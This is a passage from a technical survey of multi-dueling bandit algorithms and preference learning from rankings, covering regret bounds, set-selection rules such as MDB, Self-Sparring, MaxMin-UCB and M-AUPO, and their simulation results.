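| A, B | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| B, C | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| A, B, C | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Adding A to a duel between B and C leaves the summed regret unchanged but lowers the average regret by a third. The gap between the two measures grows with the size of the set. Showing fifty typical arms at once incurs 25 times the summed regret of a duel between two of them but no more average regret, so an algorithm scored on the average can explore widely with little regret.

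Sui and colleagues use the sum because in many applications, such as clinical treatment, each arm played has its own cost. The average suits a merged page of search results, where each ranking supplies only part of the page. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, also take an average, but they measure the shortfall in weights instead of win probabilities. If A's weight is scaled to 1, B's shortfall is 1/2 instead of 1/6. Regret figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

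### Showing every plausible arm

The multi-dueling problem came from search evaluation. Multileaving extends interleaving to three or more rankings, using clicks on the merged list to score all of them at once. Early studies repeatedly compared a fixed set of rankings. This found the best ranking faster than a series of interleaved pairs and about as accurately, but users kept seeing results from rankings that had already done badly.

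Brost, Seldin and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation*, proposed a rule for choosing which rankings to include. Their algorithm, MDB, computes two upper confidence bounds for every pair:

narrow bound = win rate + √(α ln t / n)

wide bound = win rate + √(β α ln t / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons between the two arms, and the recommended settings are α = 0.5 and β = 1.5. An arm is plausible under a bound if its value against every rival is at least 1/2. In each round:

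- If exactly one arm is plausible under the narrow bound, MDB plays it alone.
- If several are, MDB shows every arm that is plausible under the wide bound.
- If none is, MDB shows all the arms.

Suppose that A, B and C have appeared together in 40 rounds. B has beaten A 13 times, C has beaten A 10 times and C has beaten B 13 times. In round 41 the narrow bonus is 0.22 and the wide one is 0.26. B's narrow bound against A is 0.54, so A and B are both plausible and the algorithm has to explore. C's narrow bound against A is only 0.47, but its wide bound is 0.51, so C joins the set. If B had already been ruled out, the algorithm would have played A alone. The wide bound only adds arms to exploration rounds that would happen anyway, which reduces the number of such rounds needed later.

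In simulations with 51 or 201 arms, MDB had less than a tenth of the regret of RMED1, the best of the pairwise algorithms tested. On search data, MDB's regret was lower by a factor of about 3 for Microsoft's 136 rankers and by a factor of 10 to 100 for three other datasets. Its regret also barely rose as the number of rankers grew from 10 to 145.

Much of this advantage comes from the setting. In its opening round with 51 arms, MDB observes 1,275 pairwise results while RMED1 observes one, yet both rounds add a similar amount of average regret. The results show that multileaving is worth using when it is available, but they are weaker evidence that the selection rule is good. MDB also has no limit on the size of a set and no proved regret bound.

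A large set can also change the result of a comparison. Brost and colleagues call this distortion, and traced the worst case to one Microsoft ranker that scores documents only by past clicks. It is very good at finding one or two relevant documents but cannot distinguish between the rest. In a duel it supplies half of the page and does well, but among many rankers it does badly. With the noisiest simulated users, no ranker in a set of three beat the true Condorcet winner in most of 3,000 comparisons. In sets of 100, 41% of rankers did. This was the only setting in which MDB did not do substantially better than RMED1. Without the click-based ranker, the 41% fell to below 3%.

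### Self-Sparring

Self-Sparring, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, always fills exactly k places. It adapts Sparring, which runs a separate bandit for each place, by using a single bandit for all of them. Each arm has one count of wins and one of losses, both starting at zero. In each round, the algorithm:

1. draws a value for every arm from a Beta distribution with parameters wins + 1 and losses + 1, and gives the first place to the arm with the highest value;
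2. repeats this with fresh draws for each of the other places, so the same arm can appear more than once;
3. shows the set and observes the results of some or all of its pairs;
4. adds η to the winner's wins and to the loser's losses for each result, where η is a learning rate.

Suppose A has 20 wins and 10 losses, B has 14 and 14, and C has 6 and 16. With four places, the draws might produce the set A, B, A, A. If the feedback covers all six pairs, there are three duels between A and B and three between copies of A. If A wins two of the three against B and η = 1, B moves to 15 wins and 16 losses. A gains two wins and one loss from those duels, plus three wins and three losses from playing itself, and moves to 25 wins and 14 losses. As evidence for A accumulates, A fills more of the places, until the set usually consists of four copies of A and adds no regret.

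Duplicates make sense in search, where a ranking that fills two places in the set supplies more of the page, but less sense when a person is choosing among written answers and would see the same text twice.

The counts measure each option's success against a pool of rivals that keeps changing. If opponents are equally likely to be A, B or C, B wins half of its comparisons. Once nearly all opponents are A, B wins only a third. A's win rate falls from 0.66 to 0.5 over the same period because A is now compared mostly with itself. A Beta posterior assumes a fixed win probability, but here the probability changes while the counts still include results from earlier pools. The spread of the distribution therefore isn't a reliable measure of uncertainty.

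The learning rate η moves the method further from Bayes' rule. In their experiments with pairs, Sui and colleagues set η to 3.5, which makes ten wins count as 35. This has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power of 3.5, whereas tempering to correct for dependent comparisons requires a power below 1. They tuned η for low regret over 20,000 rounds, and a narrower distribution makes the algorithm stop exploring sooner. For larger sets, they used η = 1.

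Self-Sparring can still find the best arm, A, because the counts are stable only when A fills almost every place. If B filled almost every place, its win rate would approach 1/2, since it would mostly play itself, but A's would approach 2/3, so A would start to win the draws. When A fills almost every place, its win rate approaches 1/2 while B's approaches 1/3 and C's 1/5, so neither displaces it. The random draws also guarantee that no arm is permanently excluded.

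The proof needs an assumption called approximate linearity. In the form that the proof uses, there must be a constant κ > 0 such that, for every arm j and every opponent l,

Δ(best, l) − Δ(j, l) ≥ κ Δ(best, j),

where Δ(i, j) is again P(i, j) − 1/2. The best arm must therefore do better than j against every opponent, by an amount that grows with its margin over j. The weights 4, 2 and 1 satisfy this with κ = 0.8. The earlier four-arm matrix does not, because B does better than A against C.

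Under this assumption, the probability that Self-Sparring plays the best arm approaches 1, and its regret eventually grows at the rate N ln T / Δ, where Δ is the margin between the best two arms. The guarantee is asymptotic and takes effect after a number of rounds that depends on the problem, which Sui and colleagues do not bound.

The experiments on Self-Sparring tested sets of four with 16 arms. In one simulation the best arm had a utility of 0.8 and the others 0.2, and in another the others were spread evenly from 0.7 down to 0.2. Self-Sparring had clearly lower regret than both MDB and a version of Sparring with one bandit per place in the set. It also did better than MDB on 50 random sets of 16 rankers from the Microsoft data, each chosen to have a Condorcet winner. With ordinary duels it was competitive, but Double Thompson Sampling usually had slightly lower regret.

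A second version replaces the counts with a Gaussian process that models each option's chance of beating the best one. It had lower regret than a Gaussian-process version of Sparring on two standard test functions, but it has no proven regret bound.

### Building a set one challenger at a time

Saha and Gopalan's MaxMin-UCB chooses sets without duplicates and works with top-m feedback under the Plackett–Luce model. It uses rank-breaking, which is safe under this model, and, like RUCB, stores only a win rate and an upper confidence bound for each pair.

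The algorithm first lists the candidates, meaning the arms whose upper bounds exceed 1/2 against every rival. If there is only one, it plays that arm alone. Otherwise it starts a set with one candidate and adds m challengers, making m + 1 arms. An arm that has been the sole candidate keeps the first place in the set as long as it remains a candidate.

Suppose there are five arms, m = 2, and A holds the first place. A, B, C and D are all candidates, but E is not. The upper bounds for the possible challengers are:

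| Challenger | Against A | Against B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 0.62 | – | – |
| **C** | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| **D** | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **E** | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

B has the highest bound against A, so it takes the second place. For the third place, the algorithm finds each remaining arm's smallest bound against the arms already in the set and picks the arm whose smallest bound is highest. C has a higher bound than D against A, but its bound against B is only 0.52. D's smallest bound is 0.55, so the set is A, B and D. The rule favours arms that could still beat every arm already chosen, since an arm that loses to any of them can't be the best.

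The algorithm tests which of the remaining arms are plausible winners when compared only with each other. If there are too few to fill the set, it adds them all and repeats the test on the rest.

A rater who ranks B first and A second in this set has also placed D last, so the answer gives the order within all three pairs. The algorithm therefore shows m + 1 arms even if the rater could view more. With winner feedback, m is 1, so MaxMin-UCB shows only pairs even when larger sets are allowed. The algorithm's regret grows like (N/m) ln T for a fixed set of weights.

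Saha and Gopalan compared MaxMin-UCB with Self-Sparring in seven simulated environments, with up to ten arms per set and a ranking of the best five as feedback. MaxMin-UCB had lower regret in all of them, and Self-Sparring's regret varied more between runs. The setup favours MaxMin-UCB, because Self-Sparring was designed for pairwise results and can include several copies of the same arm in a set, which makes the ranking less informative.

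Sometimes the goal is a good set instead of a single arm. In Saha and Gopalan's example, a drinks company develops several variants and wants to sell the best k. The company must always offer k drinks, so offering only the best one no longer gives zero regret. A recursive version of MaxMin-UCB finds the best arm first, then the second best, and so on until the set has k arms. It then keeps showing that set, but temporarily replaces the weakest member with any outside arm that might still belong. Given full rankings, its regret grows like (N − k) ln T / k. The hardest part is distinguishing the kth best arm from the (k + 1)th.

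### Filling the set with candidates

MultiRUCB, which *Dueling Bandits* introduced for sets of up to k arms, is closer to MDB. It assumes that the algorithm observes the result of every pair in the set, and it uses one upper bound per pair to list the candidates. If there is only one candidate, the algorithm plays it alone, and if there are two to k, it shows all of them.

When more than k candidates remain, the algorithm has to leave some out. If an earlier round left only one candidate, and that arm is still plausible, the algorithm treats it as the favourite. Half of the time it shows the favourite with k − 1 other candidates chosen at random, and half of the time it draws all k from the others. If there is no favourite, it draws all k at random. Giving priority to the favourite helps because comparisons with the best arm usually reveal weaker arms fastest.

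The proved regret grows like ln T, and the main term contains the factor

(k + 1) / (k − 1),

which is 3 for pairs, 1.67 for sets of four and 1.22 for sets of ten. Larger sets therefore improve the bound, but never by more than a factor of three, although a set of ten yields 45 pairwise results. The limit comes from the later rounds. When only two candidates remain, the algorithm shows just those two, and room for eight more arms makes no difference.

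The algorithms for fixed preferences differ in what they can show and observe:

| Algorithm | Arms shown | Feedback | Regret of a set | Proved growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDB | Any number | All pairs | Average | None |
| Self-Sparring | Exactly k, with duplicates | Any of the pairs | Sum | N ln T / Δ, eventually |
| MaxMin-UCB | 1 or m + 1 | Top-m ranking | Average, in weights | (N/m) ln T |
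| MultiRUCB | 1 to k | All pairs | Average | ln T, with a constant that falls as k grows |

In simulations with sets of 8 and 16, MultiRUCB had lower and less variable regret than MDB, Self-Sparring and the multi-way version of Sparring. The test conditions were favourable, with utilities that affected win probabilities linearly and 24 Microsoft rankers chosen because they had a total order. Neither paper compares MultiRUCB with MaxMin-UCB, so the choice depends mainly on the type of feedback. MultiRUCB suits multileaving, which scores every ranking in the set, while MaxMin-UCB suits raters who rank only their favourites.

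### When preferences change

All of these algorithms assume that preferences stay fixed. Saha, Koren and Mansour studied changing preferences for pairs, with regret based on Borda scores, and *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (Gajane, 2024) extends their problem to larger sets. In this extension, the algorithm receives only the winner of each set, and one random duel within the set decides that winner, as in the random-pair model described earlier.

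Gajane's algorithm, MiDEX, draws two arms x and y at random and fills the set with copies of them, half each. If k is odd, a coin toss decides which arm gets the extra copy. With k = 4, there are six pairs of places. Four of them match x with y, one matches x with itself and one matches y with itself. The chance that a copy of x wins is therefore

1/6 + (2/3) P(x, y).

To undo this, MiDEX subtracts 1/6 from the result and divides by 2/3. A win for x becomes 1.25 and a loss becomes −0.25, and the expected value is exactly P(x, y).

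MiDEX then estimates x's Borda score by dividing the value by N q(x) q(y), where q is the probability of drawing each arm. With ten arms, q(x) = 0.2 and q(y) = 0.1, a win gives x an estimate of 6.25 and a loss gives −1.25, while every other arm gets 0 for that round. These estimates can fall far outside the score's range of 0 to 1, but they are right on average because the division makes up for the rounds in which MiDEX does not draw the pair. The algorithm then gives each arm a weight that grows exponentially with its total estimate, and mixes in a small uniform probability so that every arm keeps a chance of selection.

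Gajane proved that expected regret is at most

8.13 (N ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

and that the worst-case lower bound for pairs, N^(1/3) T^(2/3), also holds for larger sets. Only a logarithmic factor separates the two rates, but the constant is large. With ten arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 231,000, or 0.23 per round, so it guarantees little over that period.

### Fixed or changing, without being told

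An algorithm built for fixed preferences can fail when they change, but allowing for change makes it needlessly cautious when they are fixed. Akash and colleagues designed two algorithms that work in either case without being told which applies. Both receive winner feedback under the random-pair model.

When the target is the Condorcet winner, a general conversion called MetaDueling lets an ordinary dueling algorithm work with larger sets. The dueling algorithm picks two arms, MetaDueling fills the set with copies of them, and the dueling algorithm receives the winner as if it had come from a normal duel. The copies pull every win probability towards 1/2. In a set of four, a margin of 1/6 above 1/2 shrinks to 1/9, and in very large sets margins shrink by almost half. The better arm in each pair is still more likely to win, so the Condorcet winner stays the same.

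MetaDueling can be combined with Versatile-DB, an existing dueling algorithm that handles both changing and fixed preferences. The combination has a regret bound of 8√(NT) + 2 when preferences change but one arm remains the Condorcet winner throughout. When preferences are fixed, its regret grows like the sum of ln T / Δ(i) over the arms that are not best. Both rates match the lower bounds up to constants.

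Neither rate improves with k, and Akash and colleagues explain why in their proof. Any algorithm that chooses sets can be run on ordinary duels by drawing two positions at random from each set it picks, holding a duel between the options in them, and reporting the winner back to the algorithm. Under the random-pair model, this produces the same feedback and the same average regret, so an algorithm that did better with large sets would also do better with pairs. The argument depends on the choice model and on seeing only the winner, so it does not apply to rankings or to multileaving.

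For the Borda winner, their algorithm SA-MiDEX starts by assuming that preferences are fixed. Akash and colleagues describe four stages:

1. It compares every pair in turn to establish a baseline. With ten arms and a million rounds, this takes about 22,000 rounds.
2. It then plays each remaining candidate against random opponents and removes a candidate once its Borda score is confidently below another's. The last one left plays itself.
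3. Meanwhile, it occasionally compares two random arms and checks whether the results for any pair have drifted from the baseline.
4. If the drift is too large, it switches permanently to a method like MiDEX.

The alarm has to be insensitive to avoid false positives. In the same example, if a pair has been compared 10,000 times since the baseline, its win count must differ from the predicted count by about 2,200 before the algorithm switches. A brief change in preferences can also trigger a permanent switch.

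If preferences change, the regret bound grows like

N √(T ln(NT)) + N^(1/3) T^(2/3) (ln N)^(1/3).

This matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors once T exceeds N⁴, which is 10,000 rounds for ten arms but 100 million for a hundred.

For fixed preferences, the upper and lower bounds on regret are still far apart. Let g(i) be the difference between the best Borda score and that of arm i. For each arm that is not best, the upper bound contains a term of N ln(NT) / g(i)², while the published lower bound has ln T / g(i). Ignoring logarithms, these differ by a factor of N / g(i), which is 100 for ten arms and a difference of 0.1. The factor of 1 / g(i) arises because each comparison with a random opponent can add a constant amount of regret, even when arm i is nearly as good as the best. The factor of N comes from the number of comparisons allowed in the proof before an arm can be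 ruled out.

An earlier version of the paper gave a lower bound of ln T / g(i)², which would have left only the factor of N. The published version gives the weaker bound. The example that Saha, Koren and Mansour used for changing preferences suggests that the stronger bound may hold for some matrices, because in that example every informative duel adds about 0.2 to the regret, however close the best two arms are.

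## Does comparing more options at once speed up learning?

Larger sets increase learning per round a great deal when raters rank the options, but very little when raters only name a winner. A rater who ranks ten answers also has to read all ten, so the effort of reading matters too.

### Winner feedback and top-m feedback

Saha and Gopalan worked out how many rounds an algorithm needs to find a good enough arm under the Plackett–Luce model. As before, ε is the allowed shortfall and δ is the allowed chance of error. In the worst case, the number of rounds is at least of order

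(N / ε²) ln(1/δ) with winner feedback,

(N / (mε²)) ln(1/δ) with top-m feedback.

Neither formula contains k, the number of arms compared in each round. With 100 arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constants, winner feedback takes about 30,000 rounds whether each set contains two arms or fifty. If raters instead rank their top five, so that m = 5, learning takes about 6,000 rounds. With a full ranking, m equals k, so the number of rounds is inversely proportional to the set size.

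Trace-the-Best, one of Saha and Gopalan's algorithms, shows how k cancels out. It compares a running winner with a batch of k − 1 new arms for (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ) rounds. If the arm with the most wins has clearly beaten the running winner, it becomes the new running winner. The algorithm then moves on to the next k − 1 arms. Larger sets mean fewer batches, but each batch has to last longer because each arm wins less often. In the example with 100 arms, sets of ten need 11 batches and about 182,000 rounds, while pairs need 99 batches and about 328,000 rounds. No set size can halve the number of rounds that pairs need, and raters read almost three times as many answers with sets of ten as with pairs.

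Large sets may slow learning slightly if the algorithm must show exactly k arms every round. Saha and Gopalan conjecture that the ln(1/δ) factor should then be ln(k/δ). An algorithm that may also show smaller sets avoids this increase.

The pattern is the same for other goals. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) studied how to rank all N arms approximately correctly. Their algorithms include one common arm, the pivot, in every set and rank the others by how they do against it. They need on the order of N ln(N/δ) / ε² rounds with winner feedback and m times fewer with top-m feedback, and no algorithm that treats all arms alike can improve on these rates. For regret, Saha and Gopalan proved lower bounds that grow like N ln T with winner feedback and (N/m) ln T with top-m feedback, and MaxMin-UCB matches these bounds. In their simulations of MaxMin-UCB with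 50 arms and sets of up to 40, regret fell as m rose.

### Telling two nearby problems apart

Like the earlier lower bound for duels, these proofs compare two problems that differ in one arm. Here the difference is in that arm's weight. In the first, arm 1 is slightly better than the rest, which are all equal. In the second, another arm a has a higher weight, which makes it the best. The algorithm needs enough evidence to tell the two problems apart.

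The evidence from one round is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the feedback that the two problems would produce. It equals the average change in the log odds between them, measured in nats, or natural-log units. If D(S) is the divergence for set S, then

sum over sets S of (expected rounds showing S) × D(S) ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)),

which is 2.12 nats for δ = 0.05. A set without arm a contributes nothing, because the two problems predict the same feedback for it. The same condition holds for every arm that could take the place of a, so the algorithm has to gather about 2.12 nats on each of them.

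As a simplified example, suppose every arm in a set has weight 1, and the alternative raises one arm's weight to 1.2. In a duel, this raises the arm's chance of winning from 50% to 54.5%, a divergence of 0.0041. In a set of ten, the chance rises from 10% to 11.8%, a divergence of 0.0016. But the larger set tests ten arms at once instead of two, so its total divergence across arms is 0.016, compared with 0.008 for the duel. With winner feedback, the total stays below 0.018 however large the set is.

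With a ranking, the divergences of successive choices add up, so knowing the first three places in a set of ten gives almost exactly three times as much evidence as knowing only the winner. The table shows roughly how many rounds it takes to gather 2.12 nats of evidence on each of 99 arms.

| Feedback | Total evidence per round | Rounds | Answers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | 0.008 | 25,300 | 51,000 |
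| Winner of ten | 0.016 | 13,400 | 134,000 |
| Top three of ten | 0.046 | 4,500 | 45,000 |
| Full ranking of ten | 0.122 | 1,700 | 17,000 |

Ranking ten options at a time takes about a fifteenth as many rounds as using duels, but reduces the number of answers read only by a factor of three. Even with very long rankings, that factor would be only slightly above four.

These results are for hard problems, in which the arms are nearly equal. When one arm stands out, large sets can work well with winner feedback. Suppose the best of 100 arms has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 1. The best arm wins a set of ten with probability 92%. Dividing the arms into ten sets, showing each set once, and then showing a set of the ten winners finds the best arm 84% of the time in 11 rounds. A knockout of single duels finds it 93% of the time but takes 99 rounds.

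*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (October 2026) uses the same kind of argument for full rankings. It measures the gap between utilities relative to the spread of the rater's errors. For small gaps, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of this ratio, so doubling the spread quadruples the number of rounds. If ranking ten answers made a rater's errors twice as large as in a duel, the fifteenfold advantage would shrink to less than fourfold.

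### Cost per round and cost per answer read

In the running example, the best query depends on the information the algorithm already has. Suppose the weights of A, B and C are either (4, 2, 1) or (2, 4, 1), and the first is true. The table gives the expected information from each kind of feedback and the average amount of reading needed to reach odds of about 100 to 1.

| Feedback | Nats per round | Nats per answer read | Rounds | Answers read |
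|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.231 | 0.116 | 20 | 40 |
| Random pair | 0.108 | 0.054 | 43 | 85 |
| Winner of three | 0.198 | 0.066 | 23 | 70 |
| Ranking of three | 0.271 | 0.090 | 17 | 51 |
| Three separate duels | 0.323 | 0.054 | 14 | 85 |

Adding C to the duel between A and B makes winner feedback less informative. C wins one round in seven under either hypothesis, so those rounds don't help distinguish the hypotheses. Each of the other rounds is as informative as a duel between A and B, so the average information per round falls from 0.231 to 6/7 × 0.231 = 0.198.

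A ranking of three recovers some of this loss because it still orders A and B when C wins. Per answer read, it is better than comparing a random pair but worse than comparing A with B directly. The algorithm can choose that pair only if it already knows that A and B are the arms in doubt. Early on, when almost any pair might matter, a ranking is a good way to cover several pairs at once. Once only two arms are in contention, including a third mostly means more answers to read.

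Three separate duels give the most information per round but also require the most reading, because every answer appears twice.

Raters can sometimes provide more information about the answers they have already read. In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, Grillo and Zappalà (2026) ask a decision-maker to rank a few alternatives and put blank cards between neighbours, with more cards for a larger gap. In simulations of 768 configurations, the cards added significant information beyond the ranking alone. Accuracy also increased with the number of sessions.

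### Why earlier bounds got worse with larger sets

Larger sets should also help when answers share features, but the first theoretical guarantees weakened as sets grew. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, list three earlier error bounds for ranking feedback. Zhu and colleagues' bound grows like k², where k is the set size, and the other two grow like k³. Going from pairs to sets of ten would multiply the k² bound by 25 and the k³ bounds by 125.

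Some bounds get worse as the number of answers k grows because of how they are proved. How precisely a choice determines the coefficients β depends on the curvature of its log-likelihood. Each pair of answers in the set adds to this curvature in proportion to the product of their probabilities of being chosen. For equally good answers, this product is 1/4 in a duel but only 1/100 in a set of ten. A proof that uses the smallest possible product without fully accounting for the larger number of pairs therefore gives a weaker bound for larger sets.

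Many bounds also contain a factor of e^L, where L is the maximum length allowed for β. When β has large coefficients, contests can be very one-sided, and their outcomes then reveal little about β. The full exponential factor appears in the bound when the proof treats every contest as if it were this one-sided.

### How M-AUPO chooses a set

Lee and colleagues' algorithm is called M-AUPO (Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization). In each round, it receives a random prompt with N possible answers, shows up to k of them and observes a full ranking of those shown. After T rounds, it chooses one answer for every prompt. Its error is the average shortfall in utility of these final choices, so poor answers shown during the rounds don't count toward it.

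The simpler version of M-AUPO splits each ranking into pairs. It keeps a matrix H, which plays the same role as V in the earlier rule for choosing pairs and grows with every comparison:

H ← H + p(1 − p) z zᵀ.

Here z is again the difference in features, and p is the estimated probability that the first answer beats the second. The factor p(1 − p) gives close contests more weight. To choose a set S, the algorithm scores it by

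f(S) = (1/|S|) × sum over pairs in S of p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z,

where |S| is the number of answers in the set. It starts with the highest-scoring pair and adds the answer that raises the score most. It stops when the set has k answers or when any addition would lower the score. This avoids checking all 17 trillion sets of ten that 100 answers allow.

Suppose H has 41 and 5 on its diagonal, like V in the earlier two-feature example, and the answers are again A = (1, 1), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 0). If all three seem equally good, p(1 − p) is 1/4 for every pair. B and C form the best pair, with a score of 1/2 × 1/4 × 0.224 = 0.028. Adding A brings in two more pairs and raises the score to 1/3 × 1/4 × 0.449 = 0.037, so A joins the set.

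The score divides by the number of answers, but the number of pairs grows faster, so adding an answer never lowers the score when all contests are equally close. The algorithm leaves an answer out only if its contests are too one-sided to justify including it.

The other version of M-AUPO uses the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. Its score averages the uncertainty over the rankings that the current estimates predict, which takes more computation.

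### How M-AUPO updates its estimates

Fitting β to the whole history after every round would take longer and longer. M-AUPO instead uses online mirror descent, which adjusts the previous estimate using only the latest ranking. With rank-breaking, it makes one adjustment per pair:

β ← β + η(1 − p) G⁻¹z.

In this formula, z is the winner's features minus the loser's, p is the estimated chance of that result, and η is a step size. The matrix G is H plus η times the curvature from the pairs processed so far in the same ranking, including the current pair. If the new β exceeds the length limit set by L, the algorithm moves it to the nearest permitted value, using G to measure distance.

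A likely result has p close to 1 and barely changes the estimate, while an unlikely one changes it more. The matrix makes the change smaller in directions that past comparisons have tested. With L = 1, the recommended η is 2.62. If A beats C when the predicted probability was 0.5, the second coefficient rises by about 0.23. If A beats B at the same predicted probability, the first coefficient rises by only 0.03, because the algorithm already has much more data about that coefficient.

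The computation per round does not grow with the number of past rounds. It does grow with k, since longer rankings contain more pairs.

### The bounds, and what they mean for reading

Lee and colleagues proved that the error of M-AUPO is at most of order

(d/T) × √(sum over rounds t of 1/|Sₜ|),

up to logarithmic factors and a second term that shrinks faster with T. When every set has k answers, this becomes

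d / √(kT).

The proof combines three facts:

1. Each round tests directions that are still uncertain, and the total uncertainty it can find over all rounds is of order d. A set of k answers accounts for k × f(S) of this total, so f(S) averages about d/(kT).
2. The chosen set always scores at least as high as any pair. This includes the pair that matters at the end, namely the best answer and the one that the algorithm finally picks. The uncertainty about the difference between them is therefore of order √(d/(kT)).
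3. The error in β, measured on the same scale, is of order √d. Multiplying the two gives d/√(kT).

Comparing ten options at once instead of two reduces the bound by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which means the algorithm reaches the same bound in a fifth as many rounds. Lee and colleagues derived similar results for an algorithm that also chooses the prompt and for a form of weak regret.

If effort is measured by the number of answers read, kT, rather than the number of rounds, the upper bound gives no reason to prefer large sets. Someone who can read 12,000 answers can ask for 6,000 duels or 1,200 rankings of ten, and the upper bound is d/√12,000 in both cases.

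Large sets can still save money if each round has a fixed cost. If reading the prompt takes as long as reading two answers, a rater can read two thirds more answers in sets of ten than in pairs in the same total reading time, and the bound falls by 23%. This assumes that ranking ten answers takes no extra time, which is unlikely for human raters.

Lee and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order

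d / (k√T).

The lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √k. The gap matters because, for a fixed number of answers read, the lower bound falls as the sets get larger. If some algorithm could reach it, sets of ten would reduce the error by a factor of 2.2 compared with pairs, for the same amount of reading.

The lower bound is probably the loose one. Its proof treats a ranking as a series of choices and bounds the information from each choice by summing the contributions of all the answers still available. Each contribution should be weighted by the answer's probability of being chosen, but the proof replaces each probability with 1. Because the true probabilities sum to 1, keeping them would reduce a factor of k² in the proof to k. The lower bound would then appear to be of order d/√(kT) for large T, the same as the upper bound. This would also fit Saha and Gopalan's result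 that full rankings reduce the number of rounds by a factor of k, not k².

In the rank-breaking version of the upper bound, the second term is of order d²e^(6L)/T. With d = 5, k = 5 and L = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this term is larger than the first for about the first 20 million rounds. The full-likelihood version has an additional factor of k⁴ in this term. The guarantee that larger sets help is therefore of little use for short experiments.

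The rank-breaking proof also uses a confidence region that barely widens with k, although one would expect it to widen more because the pairs in a ranking are not independent. The dependence on k is better supported for the full likelihood.

### Simulations of M-AUPO

In the main simulation by Lee and colleagues, M-AUPO's error fell as the maximum set size rose from 2 to 3, 5, 7 and 10. The simulation had 100 prompts, 100 answers per prompt and five features. They averaged the results over 20 runs of 200 rounds each. Because the number of rounds was the same for every set size, the runs with sets of ten used five times as many answers as the runs with pairs.

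They compared M-AUPO with three other methods:

- **Uniform** shows k answers chosen at random.
- **Best&Ref** always shows a pair, consisting of the answer with the highest estimated utility and a random one.
- **DopeWolfe**, by Kiran Thekumparampil and colleagues, looks for the sets that would together reduce uncertainty about β most. Because there are so many possible sets, it considers only a random sample of them at each step.

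The table shows the final errors with sets of five, except for Best&Ref.

| Method | Full likelihood | Rank-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Best&Ref | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Random sets of five had little more than half the error of Best&Ref's chosen pairs, but required reading 2.5 times as many answers. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers read, the extra reading alone would reduce 0.14 to about 0.09, so it may account for most of the advantage. Comparing Uniform with M-AUPO is a better test of the selection rule because both could show the same number of answers. M-AUPO's error was at most half of Uniform's.

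Random sets did much worse than M-AUPO in another simulation, where most answers had features that revealed almost nothing about β. DopeWolfe did slightly better than M-AUPO when there was only one prompt, the problem it was designed for. With many prompts, it treats each one separately and cannot use what it has learned from the others, so in the main simulation it had an average of two rounds per prompt. It also took 331 seconds to run 200 rounds with sets of ten, compared with 1.3 seconds for the rank-breaking version of M-AUPO.

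DopeWolfe's error also fell as the sets grew, although its theoretical bound rises with k. This supports the view that the earlier bounds were loose.

Rank-breaking had lower error than the full likelihood for every method, but the small differences mean little. Best&Ref's errors differed by 0.01 even though it shows only pairs, for which the two likelihoods are identical. M-AUPO's error fell more, from 0.04 with the full likelihood to 0.02 with rank-breaking. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the selection rule, which is exact with rank-breaking but relied on five simulated rankings per calculation with the full likelihood. Simulations by Zhu and colleagues compared the two likelihoods on the same rankings, whereas the two versions of M-AUPO also collect different rankings, so the results don't conflict.

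Lee and colleagues then used two datasets of real questions. TREC-DL has 100 candidate answers per question and NECTAR has seven. They drew 5,000 prompts from each, ran the rank-breaking version for 20,000 rounds, and averaged the results over ten runs. A small language model, Gemma-2B, supplied 2,048 features for each answer. A reward model based on Mistral-7B supplied the true utilities and generated the rankings, so no people took part.

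M-AUPO's error again fell as the maximum set size rose from 2 to 7. The final errors with sets of three are listed below. Lee and colleagues rescaled them to fit both datasets on one chart, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | TREC-DL | NECTAR |
|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Best&Ref (pairs) | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Uniform | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| M-AUPO | 0.22 | 0.17 |

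Random sets of three had a slightly lower error than chosen pairs on TREC-DL and the same error on NECTAR, although they required 50% more reading. Choosing the sets reduced the error by 24% on TREC-DL and 19% on NECTAR compared with random sets of the same size. DopeWolfe was at a particular disadvantage on TREC-DL, where it sampled at most 1,000 of the 161,700 possible sets of three.

M-AUPO did not always show as many answers as it could, because further answers were not worth including by its measure of uncertainty. On NECTAR, it showed an average of 4.8 answers out of a possible seven. In the main simulation, the rank-breaking version showed about 22 out of a possible 50.

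### Rankings from a vision-language model

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (August 2026), Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs tested different set sizes with a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the rater. It ranked pictures of a simulated robot arm by how close the robot was to completing its task. A reward model learned from these rankings, and the robot learned to maximise the reward.

Each run lasted 100,000 steps, divided into 200 stages. After a warm-up of 18 stages, the program sent the model four queries per stage, 728 in total. Each query contained two to five randomly chosen pictures. Katkuri and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings with either the full likelihood or rank-breaking. They also included RL-VLM-F, an existing method that calls the model twice for each pair, first to describe the pictures and then to choose between them. The table shows the average success rates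 over five runs.

| Method | k | Pictures compared per run | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 3 | 2,184 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Full likelihood | 4 | 2,912 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Full likelihood | 5 | 3,640 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rank-breaking | 3 | 2,184 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
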